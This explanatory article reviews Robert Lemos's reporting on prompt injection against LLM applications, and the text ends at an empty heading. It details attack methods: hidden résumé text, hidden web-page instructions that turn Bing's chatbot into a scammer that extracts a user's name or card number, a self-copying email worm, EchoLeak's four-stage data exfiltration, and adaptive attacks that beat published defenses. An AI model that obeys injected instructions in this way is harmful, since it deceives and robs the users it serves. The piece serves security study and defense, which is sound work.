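# Robert Lemos's Dark Reading coverage of prompt injection attacks on LLM applications

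## Robert Lemos and the problem of prompt injection

Robert Lemos is a technology journalist who covers computer security for Dark Reading, a trade publication for security professionals. A former research engineer, he has reported on technology for more than 25 years, according to his SC Media biography. His work has appeared in more than two dozen publications, including CNET News.com, MIT's Technology Review and Wired News. He has won five journalism awards, including one for the best online deadline reporting of 2003, which recognized his coverage of the Blaster worm that spread across Windows computers that summer. He also analyzes data himself, for example on the shortage of cybersecurity workers.

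Since 2023 Lemos has written several articles about prompt injection, an attack in which text given to an application makes it follow the attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. The applications use a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text that produces text in reply to text. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all run on such models. An LLM application is any product that gives an LLM instructions and data, such as a chatbot, an email summarizer or a document assistant. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) recounts that researchers first identified the attack in 2022, and collects working exploits for products from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google.

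### How the attack works

In an assistant that summarizes email, for example, the developer writes standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, that tell the model to summarize messages in two or three sentences. The user asks for a summary of the newest message, and the application fetches that message, which somebody else wrote. The application then joins the instructions, the request and the message into one sequence of text, typically with markers to show where each part begins, and passes it to the model. The model writes its reply by predicting, a fragment at a time, what should come next given everything in the sequence.

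Now suppose the message comes from a colleague, who writes that Thursday's budget meeting has moved to Friday at ten. Below her signature, she asks any software that summarizes the email to end with a fact about penguins. A good summary would give the new time and perhaps mention the odd request. The model may instead give the new time and add that emperor penguins can dive deeper than 500 meters. If it does, the colleague has controlled part of what someone else's assistant wrote, without writing code or having access to the account or the software.

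This happens because the model can't reliably distinguish which parts of the sequence it should obey. The markers help somewhat, but they are just more input. Developers also train models to give the system prompt priority, but this only makes a wrong response less likely. Developers can't have the model disregard every outside instruction either, because a user might ask the assistant to do whatever the colleague's email requests. Whether a sentence is an order or a piece of information depends on what the user wants, not only on its wording.

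Official descriptions of the flaw agree on this. *Prompt injection*, a government advisory from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, traces the problem to systems that process instructions and data together. In April 2026, the Center for Internet Security still attributed the attacks to "a basic limitation in current large language models" (*New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk*, 2026). Two months later, Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes security guidance for software developers, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at the Infosecurity Europe trade event (Poireault, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, 2026).

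The penguin is harmless because this assistant can only write summaries. The same trick does more damage in more powerful applications. In one scenario from OWASP's *LLM01*, a user asks an assistant to summarize a web page. The page contains an instruction to delete the user's email, and the assistant follows it using a plugin, an add-on that connects the model to another service. In another scenario, instructions on the page cause the model to insert an image whose web address contains a summary of the conversation. When the user's browser tries to load the image, it sends that summary to the attacker.

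### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Security professionals often explain prompt injection by comparing it with SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. Programs use the SQL language to query databases. A carelessly written login page builds its query by pasting whatever the visitor typed into a command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the command the database runs. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* makes this comparison, noting that in both attacks the attacker disguises commands as ordinary user input.

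Parameterized queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with an empty slot for the name, and the database works out the command's structure before filling the slot. It then treats whatever the visitor typed as a value to look up. SQL injection still occurs where developers skip this step, but they know how to prevent it. SubDepth Tech's *Prompt Injection*, a blog post comparing the two attacks, describes SQL injection as a solved problem.

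An LLM has no such slot. It has to process an email's meaning to summarize it, and it responds to instructions through that same processing. Developers can label the email as untrusted, as OWASP recommends, which makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out. IBM notes that some experts prefer to compare prompt injection to social engineering, the tricking of people, since the attacker uses plain language and no malicious code. That comparison seems more useful for anyone designing a defense. A company can't make its employees impossible to deceive, so it limits what one deceived employee can do. OWASP similarly advised in 2023 giving the model the least access it needs and having a person approve any step such as sending or deleting email.

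### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the application's user and types in the instructions. In IBM's example, a user tells a translation app to ignore its directions and print a taunt. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions into content that the application will read later, such as a website or a file. The penguin line was an indirect injection. OWASP adds that the text can be invisible to people, as long as the model processes it.

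Direct and indirect attacks tend to harm different people. A direct attack mostly harms the company that runs the application, especially when the application can access things the user can't. OWASP gives the example of an attacker who prompts a support chatbot to query private data stores. An indirect attack usually harms the user, who may only have asked for a summary, because the attacker can use whatever permissions the user gave the application.

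OWASP's 2023 definition equated direct injection with "jailbreaking", the common name for talking a model out of its safety rules, and so confused how the text gets in with what the attacker wants. Lemos's November 2024 article *AI About-Face* sorts attacks by route alone. Commands that someone enters into the model's interface are direct, and statements in documents, web pages or databases that the model takes in are indirect. According to SC Media, OWASP's 2025 edition also distinguished the two forms more clearly and took account of models that handle images and other media. It added coverage of retrieval-augmented generation, in which an application looks up documents and adds them to the text it sends the model.

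### The OWASP LLM Top 10

Those definitions come from the first entry in the OWASP LLM Top 10, a ranked list of security risks in LLM applications. Prompt injection has held first place in every edition. Version 1.0 was released on August 1, 2023, version 1.1 on October 16, 2023, and the 2025 edition on November 18, 2024 (OWASP, 2024). The current edition, for 2026, came out on August 3 of this year (OWASP, 2026).

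For most of that time the ranking reflected expert opinion. According to OWASP (2023), a group of nearly 500 experts, more than 125 of them active contributors, wrote up 43 threats and voted to narrow the list to ten. For 2026 the project also used recorded incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells application security tools, reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

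On the incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten altogether.

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", meaning that security teams know the attack well and work hard against it, so fewer successful cases reach the databases. That may be right, but the databases could also be missing cases. They mainly record flaws in particular products, so a case in which a model follows a planted instruction may never be recorded, or may be filed under whatever leaked. The incident data can't show which explanation is correct, and prompt injection's first place in 2026 still rests mostly on practitioners' judgment.

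The rest of the 2026 list focuses more on AI agents, which are LLM applications that can take actions such as sending mail or changing files. "Excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. Only prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure rank higher, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The prompt injection entry now also covers instructions hidden in images, audio or video, and instructions that persist in an application's memory. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said in OWASP's announcement (2026) that security must now assume AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and put enforceable controls around what it can reach and do. OWASP had also started a separate top ten for agents in December 2025.

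### Lemos's articles on the subject

Lemos's articles on prompt injection include the four below. He does not mention the OWASP list in any of them. The earliest appeared a week before OWASP released version 1.0 of the list, and the articles from January 2024 and May 2025 report on other organizations' classifications.

- July 25, 2023: *ChatGPT, Other Generative AI Apps Prone to Compromise, Manipulation* (2023), on researchers who took control of chatbots with instructions hidden in documents, web pages and email.
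- January 24, 2024: *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks*, on two attempts to classify the risks of LLMs, and on doubts about the defenses.
- November 2024: *AI About-Face*, on a defensive system that turns prompt injection against attackers. George Mason University (2024) listed it among that month's press coverage of its researchers.
- May 7, 2025: *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025), on Microsoft's catalog of agent failures, including an email agent with a poisoned memory.

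Other Dark Reading writers also cover prompt injection. Schwartz's *LLMs & Malicious Code Injections* (2024), for instance, is about a discussion among security chiefs at that year's RSA Conference.

The November 2024 article differs from the others because the defender injects the prompts. Lemos reported on Mantis, a system built at George Mason University to protect computers against attackers who use LLMs to break in. The attacking LLM repeatedly assesses the situation, picks an action, carries it out and analyzes the target's response. Mantis exploits the last step by setting up decoys, such as a fake file server or login page, and letting the attacker get into one. The decoy's response contains instructions to the attacking model, which processes them with the rest of the response. This is indirect injection by both OWASP's definition and Lemos's.

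The instructions can waste the attacker's time and computing budget by keeping the model busy on a target it never quite reaches. Evgenios Kornaropoulos, one of the researchers, told Lemos that the model will "keep trying on the same loop" as long as it seems close to success. The instructions can also let the defender hack back, by getting the attacking model to open a connection through which the defender can run commands on the attacker's machine. Formatting characters can hide the text from a human attacker watching the screen.

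*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024), the paper Lemos covered, reported that Mantis was more than 95% effective against automated attacks, and he repeated the figure. It isn't a success rate for prompt injection in general. Dario Pasquini, the paper's lead author, told Lemos that injection is normally "a little bit more difficult" and guessed that the complexity of the break-in task made these models easier to divert. The experiments also date from 2024, and attackers now have newer models.

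Lemos also quoted an outside source, Dan Grant of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, who said that LLMs were so far automating attacks that defenders already knew and called them "a force multiplier". Lemos quoted Giuseppe Ateniese, a professor at George Mason, describing the weakness that Mantis exploits as "very hard to patch". The only remedy Ateniese could offer for now was to put a person in the loop, and he wondered what the LLM would then be for.

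## July 2023: hidden instructions in documents, web pages and email

The earliest of Lemos's four articles previewed an August 2023 talk at Black Hat USA, a large security conference, about taking over LLM applications with hidden text. The speakers were to be researchers from Sequire Technology, Saarland University and the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security. Lemos wrote that such text could get a job applicant past résumé-checking software, make a news summary bot give only one point of view, or make a chatbot help commit fraud. He also wrote that an email could spread from one assistant to the next.

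All four are indirect injections. The researchers had already made the first three work on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, at least in tests on themselves, but the email attack had only worked in a mock-up.

### The résumé

Kai Greshake, a security researcher at Sequire, added a hidden paragraph to a PDF résumé, instructing the model to skip the evaluation and give a fixed compliment. The type was white and tiny, and Hackaday's *Get That Dream Job, With A Bit Of Text Injection* (2023) describes it as overlaid several times. A recruiter wouldn't see the paragraph, but software that extracts text from the file would pick it up. Greshake then asked the Bing chatbot in Microsoft Edge's sidebar about the candidate, and it replied that this was the most qualified person it had seen. An applicant who succeeded with this method would gain a recommendation that a busy recruiter might trust.

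Lemos took the example from a blog post that Greshake had published in May. He reported the chatbot's answer as something that had happened, but wrote only that a hiring service built on GPT-3 or GPT-4 "could be misled". He was right to make that distinction, because Greshake had tested a general chatbot that was answering his own questions, while recruiting software has its own instructions and may compare hundreds of applicants.

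Applicants have since tried the trick on real employers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés from the recruiting company hireEZ and found hidden text meant to sway the software in about 1% of them. The share jumped in 2024 and has slipped a little since, although the number of such résumés keeps growing. More than 90% of the hidden passages contained only extra skills or invented experience, with no instructions. That is closer to the keyword stuffing that website owners once used on search engines than to what Greshake did. These figures imply that fewer than one résumé in a thousand carried a hidden command. The researchers counted attempts and did not measure whether they led to interviews or jobs. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, a summary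 of the same research, adds that early models often obeyed hidden commands.

### The scammer

In the second attack, the text enters through a web page. Edge users could let the Bing chatbot read whatever page they had open, so the researchers put instructions in a part of the page's code that browsers don't display. Greshake said an attacker wouldn't need to own the page, because a comment posted on someone else's site would work, according to VICE's *Hackers Can Turn Bing’s AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*.

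The instructions gave the chatbot a new identity and a secret goal. In one test, it told the user they had won an Amazon gift card and had to log in through a link to claim it. In another, it asked for a credit card number to place an order. The attacker gets the password or card number, and the request comes from a Microsoft product the user chose to open.

Lemos showed this attack mainly through an image of the prompt, with a caption saying that it would turn the chatbot into a scammer. He also quoted Greshake's view that language models give "a certain level of autonomy to the attacker". *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the talk, has good examples of this autonomy. The gift-card instructions did not explain how to persuade anyone, and the chatbot added a time limit to the offer by itself. In a third test, the chatbot's goal was to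 learn the user's real name. A researcher playing a journalist asked about the weather. The chatbot answered, then asked about his plans for the next day, his work, and whether he wrote under a pen name. Once it had his real name, it put the name into a link and urged him to click.

The researchers played the victims themselves, so these tests show what the chatbot would write but not whether anyone would be deceived. They acknowledged that models sometimes asked for personal details blatantly.

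They also demonstrated the one-sided news summaries on Bing. When hidden text described the reader as liberal or conservative, the chatbot slanted its answers on political topics to match. Other hidden instructions made it deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, or avoid using *The New York Times* as a source.

### The email that copies itself

In the third attack, an email assistant reads a message that instructs it to send the same message to everyone in the address book. If the recipients also have assistants that read and send mail, the message can spread like a computer worm. Each assistant may also carry out any other instructions in the message.

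Lemos treated this as a prediction, writing that a service able to read, summarize and answer a user's email "could be controlled" in this way. Greshake and colleagues had already demonstrated it in an application they built on GPT-4. When the user asked the assistant to check for new mail, it fetched a prepared message, looked up three contacts and wrote a copy to each. It did this even though its standing instructions included a warning to avoid prompt injections.

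But the test favored the attacker, because the researchers passed the email to the model as a system message, the channel that normally carries the developer's instructions. No mail left the program and no second assistant read the copies, so the test showed the first step of a worm but not its spread. The slides for Greshake, Endres and colleagues' talk, *Compromising LLMs* (2023), list worms under "Future Attacks".

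### What the researchers tested and what they didn't measure

Greshake and colleagues tested three kinds of system. The first was a set of mock applications they built on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, with tools for searching the web, reading pages, handling email and storing notes. Every tool returned content the researchers had prepared. The second was Bing Chat, which they tested with web pages stored on their own computers so that the public would not encounter the instructions. The third was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type. Injections hidden in code comments sometimes changed its suggestions, but they were much less effective in larger programs.

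Lemos dated the paper to May 2023, but a first version came out in February. The researchers acknowledge in their slides that the attacks were still largely speculative at that point. They got access to Bing's chatbot only after releasing that version, and found that the attacks worked there too.

The researchers did not measure how often the attacks succeed. That would have required many versions of each prompt, many repeated runs and a range of opening questions from users, and they left it for later work. They ran no studies with real users and had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT's plugins. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) also notes that they did most of the experiments by hand on their own testbeds.

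Most of Lemos's wording fits this evidence. He wrote that the researchers would show such attacks "are possible", and they did. His statement that attackers can "often" take control of a user's session went a little further than the evidence, since nobody had counted how often attacks succeeded. Christoph Endres, Sequire's managing director, told him that reprogramming a model was "ridiculously easy". The paper gives that some support, because the researchers' prompts often worked on the first attempt, and they left their spelling mistakes in to show how easy it was. This is evidence that an attack took little skill, but not of how likely a particular company's application was to fail.

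### Who Lemos quoted

Lemos quoted only Endres and Greshake, who both worked for Sequire, a company that sold AI security services. He quoted no outside experts and nobody from Microsoft or OpenAI. He identified Sequire as an AI security startup, so an attentive reader could infer that it stood to gain from the alarm, but he didn't say so.

VICE had covered the Bing scam earlier in the year and did ask OpenAI and Microsoft for comment. OpenAI did not respond. Microsoft said that it was taking action and that the technique was "viable only in the preview version of Edge". Including that limit would have helped Lemos's readers judge how many people were exposed.

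An independent expert would probably have backed the researchers. After the talk, Willison (2023), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", called their paper "the most thorough review of prompt injection attacks I've seen yet". The researchers had also published their prompts and code, so others could check the basic claim without trusting Sequire. The lack of outside sources matters more for questions that no one could settle by running the code, such as how serious the threat was for ordinary users and how quickly vendors could reduce it.

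### Whether it could be fixed

Lemos wrote that fixing the problem "continues to be difficult", because the attacks use the same natural language that the models run on. Greshake told him that companies had been retraining their models for several months, that the models were getting harder to compromise, and that attackers needed longer and longer prompts. He said a model would now sometimes report the strange text to the user and ask what to do.

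These statements are compatible, since retraining makes attacks harder without ruling them out. In April, MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023) had similarly reported that OpenAI added known jailbreaks to its training data but users kept finding new ones. Neither Greshake nor the paper gave figures for the improvement.

The researchers ended their talk with a slide stating that "there can be no mitigation". In their paper, they more cautiously called a foolproof solution hard to imagine. Lemos's version is the mildest of the three and seems the best supported, since successful attacks on 2023 models can't establish that no defense will ever work.

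Developers could already limit the damage with controls outside the model. By then researchers had found that Bing Chat could leak a conversation through the address of an image, as in OWASP's scenario. Johann Rehberger reported this to Microsoft in April 2023 and learned of a fix on June 15, almost six weeks before Lemos's article, according to *Bing Chat*, a post on his security blog, Embrace The Red. The fix blocked this kind of leak by letting the page load images only from a few trusted domains, though the model could still be fooled. Lemos's one example of a countermeasure was weaker. When someone told OpenAI's model to take a political side, it would state the perspective before answering.

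### EchoLeak: the email prediction two years later

Greshake had told Lemos that for a personal assistant, an incoming email "can be the trigger". In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found that this was true of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams, and one of the products that Greshake and colleagues had been unable to test. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak. In outline, Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes an attack with four stages:

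1. The attacker emails an employee. The instructions read as though they were meant for the employee and never mention AI, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injections misses them.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches the company's files and messages for relevant material and picks up the attacker's email, which covers many common office topics to make this more likely.
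3. Copilot follows the instructions, takes the most sensitive information from the material it has gathered, and puts it in the web address of an image. Copilot normally removes outside links from its answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image. It accepts images only from approved domains, so the attacker routes the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, which passes the information on.

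The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so the employee had little chance of noticing. Anything Copilot had gathered could leak, including earlier chats, documents and Teams messages. The last stage of the attack bypassed the type of defense Microsoft had added to Bing Chat two years earlier.

"Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to click a link or open an attachment, though they do have to use Copilot. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes Copilot reading the email in the background, but in the more detailed *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), nothing happens until the employee asks Copilot something. This makes little practical difference for a company whose staff use Copilot every day.

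INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical). The US National Vulnerability Database rates it 7.5 (high), according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The lower score reflects a serious loss of confidentiality but no ability to alter data or interrupt the service.

Microsoft first tried to fix the flaw in April 2025, found related problems in May, and then corrected it on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. The company said no customers had been affected. Adir Gruss, a cofounder of Aim, told Goldman that five months was a very long time for such a repair, and that it took so long partly because Microsoft had to work out which teams should handle a new kind of flaw. Aim sells guardrails for AI applications, and Ravia's post ends by recommending them, so Aim's warnings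 about other companies' products deserve the same caution as Sequire's. Microsoft confirmed this flaw, though, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on Aim's word.

EchoLeak supports what Greshake said about incoming email, but not what he said about the worm. Copilot couldn't send email on its own, as Reddy and Gujral point out, so the message couldn't spread by itself.

Other researchers have taken the worm further in the laboratory. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews the best-known experiments, Morris II, which used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. Over a chain of 20 assistants, the worm's text copied itself and carried out its task almost every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the success rate fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The review concludes that such a worm is feasible, but notes that the experiments did not find one on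 public email systems. *AgentWorm* (2026) dismisses the Morris II setting as a toy and reports an attack that spread between agents on OpenClaw, a widely used agent platform. This result is stronger, but it concerns agents with broad control over a computer, not the email assistants Lemos described.

### A summarizer with no defenses

A simpler version of the email attack still works in 2026 if the developer does nothing to stop it. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Ben Gibney, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, describes an email summarizer he built that joined each message's headers and body and sent the text to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. He then compared two emails that looked almost identical in Outlook. One contained 472 extra characters in white, zero-size type, including a false invoice amount, a false date and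 an instruction not to mention the hidden notice.

He decided beforehand what would count as success, then ran each email through the summarizer ten times. All ten summaries of the clean email gave the correct contact name and deadline. All ten summaries of the other email left both out and gave the false date and an amount more than five times the real one. None mentioned the hidden text, so someone who read only the summary would have had no reason to doubt it.

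Gibney's ten failures in ten runs don't establish a failure rate for commercial products, because he deliberately left out every recommended defense. He described his setup as the most vulnerable way to build such a system. A commercial summarizer might discard invisible text before the model receives it, or mark the message as untrusted. He also used only one message and one model, with the model's randomness set to zero, so the ten runs were close to repeats of a single run. He expected other models to do similarly in an unguarded system, but didn't test any.

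## January 2024: classifying the risks and doubting the defenses

Six months after his article on Greshake's attacks, Lemos reported on two attempts to classify the risks of AI systems. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a group of security and machine learning experts, had listed 81 risks of LLMs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published a taxonomy of attacks on AI. The end of the article matters most for prompt injection. There, Apostol Vassilev, who manages a research team at NIST, calls practically all existing defenses "limited and incomplete".

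His judgment has held up well. Researchers have since broken a dozen published defenses, and an official at Britain's cybersecurity agency doubts that anyone will ever fix the flaw completely. But developers have made their models considerably harder to exploit, and most attacks found on the open web so far are crude.

### The two classifications

BIML published its list on the day Lemos's article appeared, having adapted it from a 2020 list of 78 risks in machine learning generally. The new list covers an LLM application component by component, so that engineers and security chiefs can look for the same risks in their own products. Gary McGraw, a cofounder of BIML, told Lemos that 23 of the 81 risks arise because the model is a black box. A company that builds on someone else's model usually can't find out how the developer collected and cleaned the training data. McGraw said that Google,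 OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were therefore making decisions about risk "on your behalf without you even knowing what the risks are".

NIST wanted a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. By its count, researchers had posted more than 5,000 papers on such attacks in two years, compared with fewer than 3,500 from 2011 to 2020. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), which sets out NIST's taxonomy, is voluntary guidance meant to inform later standards. The taxonomy groups attacks mainly by the attacker's goal. Against any AI system, an attacker may want to disrupt the service, make its output untrustworthy or expose private information. For generative AI, which produces text or images, NIST added a fourth goal, abuse, which means repurposing the system for the attacker's own ends.

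Lemos gave prompt injection as an example of abuse, but in the taxonomy it is a technique that can serve any of the four goals. Vassilev and colleagues drew many of their examples from Greshake and colleagues' paper. Hidden text that stops Bing's chatbot from searching is an attack on availability, and text that makes it summarize a document wrongly is an attack on integrity. Getting the chatbot to extract a user's real name violates privacy, and the email that copies itself counts as abuse.

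NIST's taxonomy also separates direct from indirect injection. It uses "jailbreak" only for direct injections intended for abuse, whereas OWASP at first called every direct injection a jailbreak.

NIST's taxonomy covers only deliberate attacks, so it leaves out design mistakes and biased data. BIML's analysis does include polluted training data and the lack of information about it, according to Duo's *For AI Risk, ‘The Real Answer Has to be Regulation’*. BIML's list would probably be more useful to a company reviewing its own product, and NIST's to someone comparing two research papers on attacks.

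### What the three sources argued

McGraw wanted governments to regulate the companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build. Lemos made part of this argument himself, writing that "government regulations are needed" because it is nearly impossible to defend a system whose workings are hidden. He also quoted BIML's paper, which calls it "folly" to control how people use LLMs without controlling how developers design them. In its announcement, in Journal of Cyber Policy's *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models*, BIML called for regulating foundation models first and their downstream use afterwards.

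This is a reasonable answer to the 23 black-box risks, since only the developer can disclose what went into a model, but it would do less about prompt injection. Lemos's article first traces many LLM security problems to the black box, while Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the attacks on LLM applications to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. ChatGPT could still follow instructions in a stranger's email even if a regulator made OpenAI publish all its training data.

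Daryan Dehghanpisheh, the president and founder of Protect AI, doubted that many attackers would bother targeting models. He said they typically want to trick a model, steal the intellectual property in it, or manipulate or extract its data, and that there are easier ways to do each. An attacker could look up a company's AI engineers on LinkedIn and deceive them by posing as someone else. Protect AI sells security for AI systems, so it stood to profit from the threat he was playing down.

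Vassilev expected "a cat-and-mouse game between attackers and defenders for a while". Lemos also paraphrased him as saying that malicious prompts can eventually get past any set of rules. That is a stronger claim than Vassilev and colleagues made in writing. They wrote that the defenses give some protection but that none is foolproof. They did cite research on theoretical limits to censoring an LLM, and because of those limits they recommended additional controls outside the model.

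The article has a broader range of sources than the July 2023 one, but it includes no reply from any of the four model developers that McGraw criticized.

### Twelve defenses against attackers who adapt

The best test of Vassilev's claim came in October 2025, from researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Developers usually test such defenses on a fixed set of known attacks, but a real attacker who fails will try something else.

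Nasr and colleagues therefore let the attacker learn. In their automated attacks, a program proposes an injection, tries it, scores the result and uses the score to improve the next one. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defenses by hand. Two of the 12 defenses deal with jailbreaks only. The other ten address prompt injection, and the automated attacks beat them at these rates:

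| Defense | Approach | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Make the user's task clearer to the model | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Train the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter out suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter out suspicious text | 71% |
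| Data Sentinel | Check whether the text diverts a model from a secret task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Run the model twice and compare its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defense |

MetaSecAlign had let through only 2% of fixed attacks, and the two defenses in the first row had let through as few as 1%. One of the filters that failed came from Dehghanpisheh's company. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks either. On a selected set of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded on every task.

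These rates don't predict how often a company that uses one of the filters will suffer a breach. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and in the filter tests they let the attacking program see how suspicious the filter rated each attempt. Someone emailing a stranger's assistant would rarely have that information. The researchers wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

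The results show that a near-zero success rate for known attacks is poor evidence of safety. They also support Vassilev's view of the defenses available in January 2024 much more firmly than the evidence he had at the time.

### The NCSC's position

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* on December 8, 2025. In it, David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, links to Nasr and colleagues' study and writes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. His main reason is that a model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions for a defense to enforce.

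David C prefers to describe an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into misusing its permissions for someone who lacks them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they can't fully repair an LLM and should reduce both the chance of an attack and the damage it can do. If a system can't tolerate the risk that remains, he writes, it may not be a good use for an LLM.

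He is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and of any product whose seller promises to "stop" prompt injection. If applications aren't designed carefully, he expects something like the decade of breaches that followed the spread of SQL databases on the web.

Developers have made similar statements. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Google's Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

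### What a low success rate means

Training and safeguards have still brought large gains. Anthropic tested its models as browser agents against a program that adapts its attacks and gets 100 attempts in each test environment. Without safeguards, 13.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% against Claude Opus 4.5. Older safeguards lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 only to 7.6%, but improved ones lowered it to 1.4%.

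An attacker who tries repeatedly may succeed even if each attempt is unlikely to work. Suppose each attempt has a 1.4% chance of success and the attempts are independent. Each then has a 98.6% chance of failing, so the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.986¹⁰⁰, or about 24%. The attacker therefore has about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. In general, with a success rate *p* and *n* attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

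Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula tends to overstate the danger. In February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat, when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking on and no safeguards. At that rate, independent attempts would make a breach almost certain within 40 tries. The measured rate after 200 tries was lower but still high, at 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Some of the test tasks were probably much harder to attack than others, so extra attempts at those gained little.

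The setting matters just as much. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without any safeguards.

Later models did better. In June 2026, adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026) reported these figures from the system card, Anthropic's published account of its model testing. According to the card, Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, also had the best result until then on a prompt injection test by the security firm Gray Swan.

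Claude Opus 5 followed, and Anthropic reported that the model's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting prompt injection. On a Gray Swan test, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The 2.0% figure already accounts for repeated attempts, so it can't be used in the formula as the success rate for a single attempt. When Opus 5 was tested as a browser agent, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

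The Decoder's headline suggests that this may have solved the problem for browsers. The result is remarkable, but if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Attackers also don't choose at random, and look for whatever the testers missed. Anthropic has since released newer models, which it describes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the Opus 5 figures are no longer its most recent.

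These gains count against the most pessimistic reading of Vassilev's claim. If breaking into an agent takes hundreds of attempts instead of five, many attackers will give up or get caught. But a company whose agent handles thousands of messages from strangers can't treat a 0.41% rate as zero.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

A different approach is to assume that the model will sometimes be fooled. David C recommends ordinary software controls that restrict an agent's actions regardless of the model's output. One simple rule, which he takes from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level.

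An assistant might be able to search its owner's files and send mail. Under this rule, the surrounding software blocks both tools once the assistant opens a stranger's email, because the stranger has no right to use them. Hidden text in the email could still cause a false summary, but it couldn't make the assistant find a contract and send it to the attacker, because the software enforces permissions independently of the model.

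But the assistant also becomes less useful. If a customer emails to ask for a copy of her invoice, the assistant can't search for the file and send it by itself, so the owner has to step in. Companies that bought an agent to save their staff such work lose some of that benefit, which probably explains some of the appeal of defenses that are supposed to keep every tool switched on.

David C also advises logging the model's inputs, outputs and actions. Attackers will probably need to refine their attempts, so a series of failed actions can reveal them early. In the calculation above, good monitoring reduces the number of attempts, even if the success rate of each one stays the same.

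### Attacks found in use

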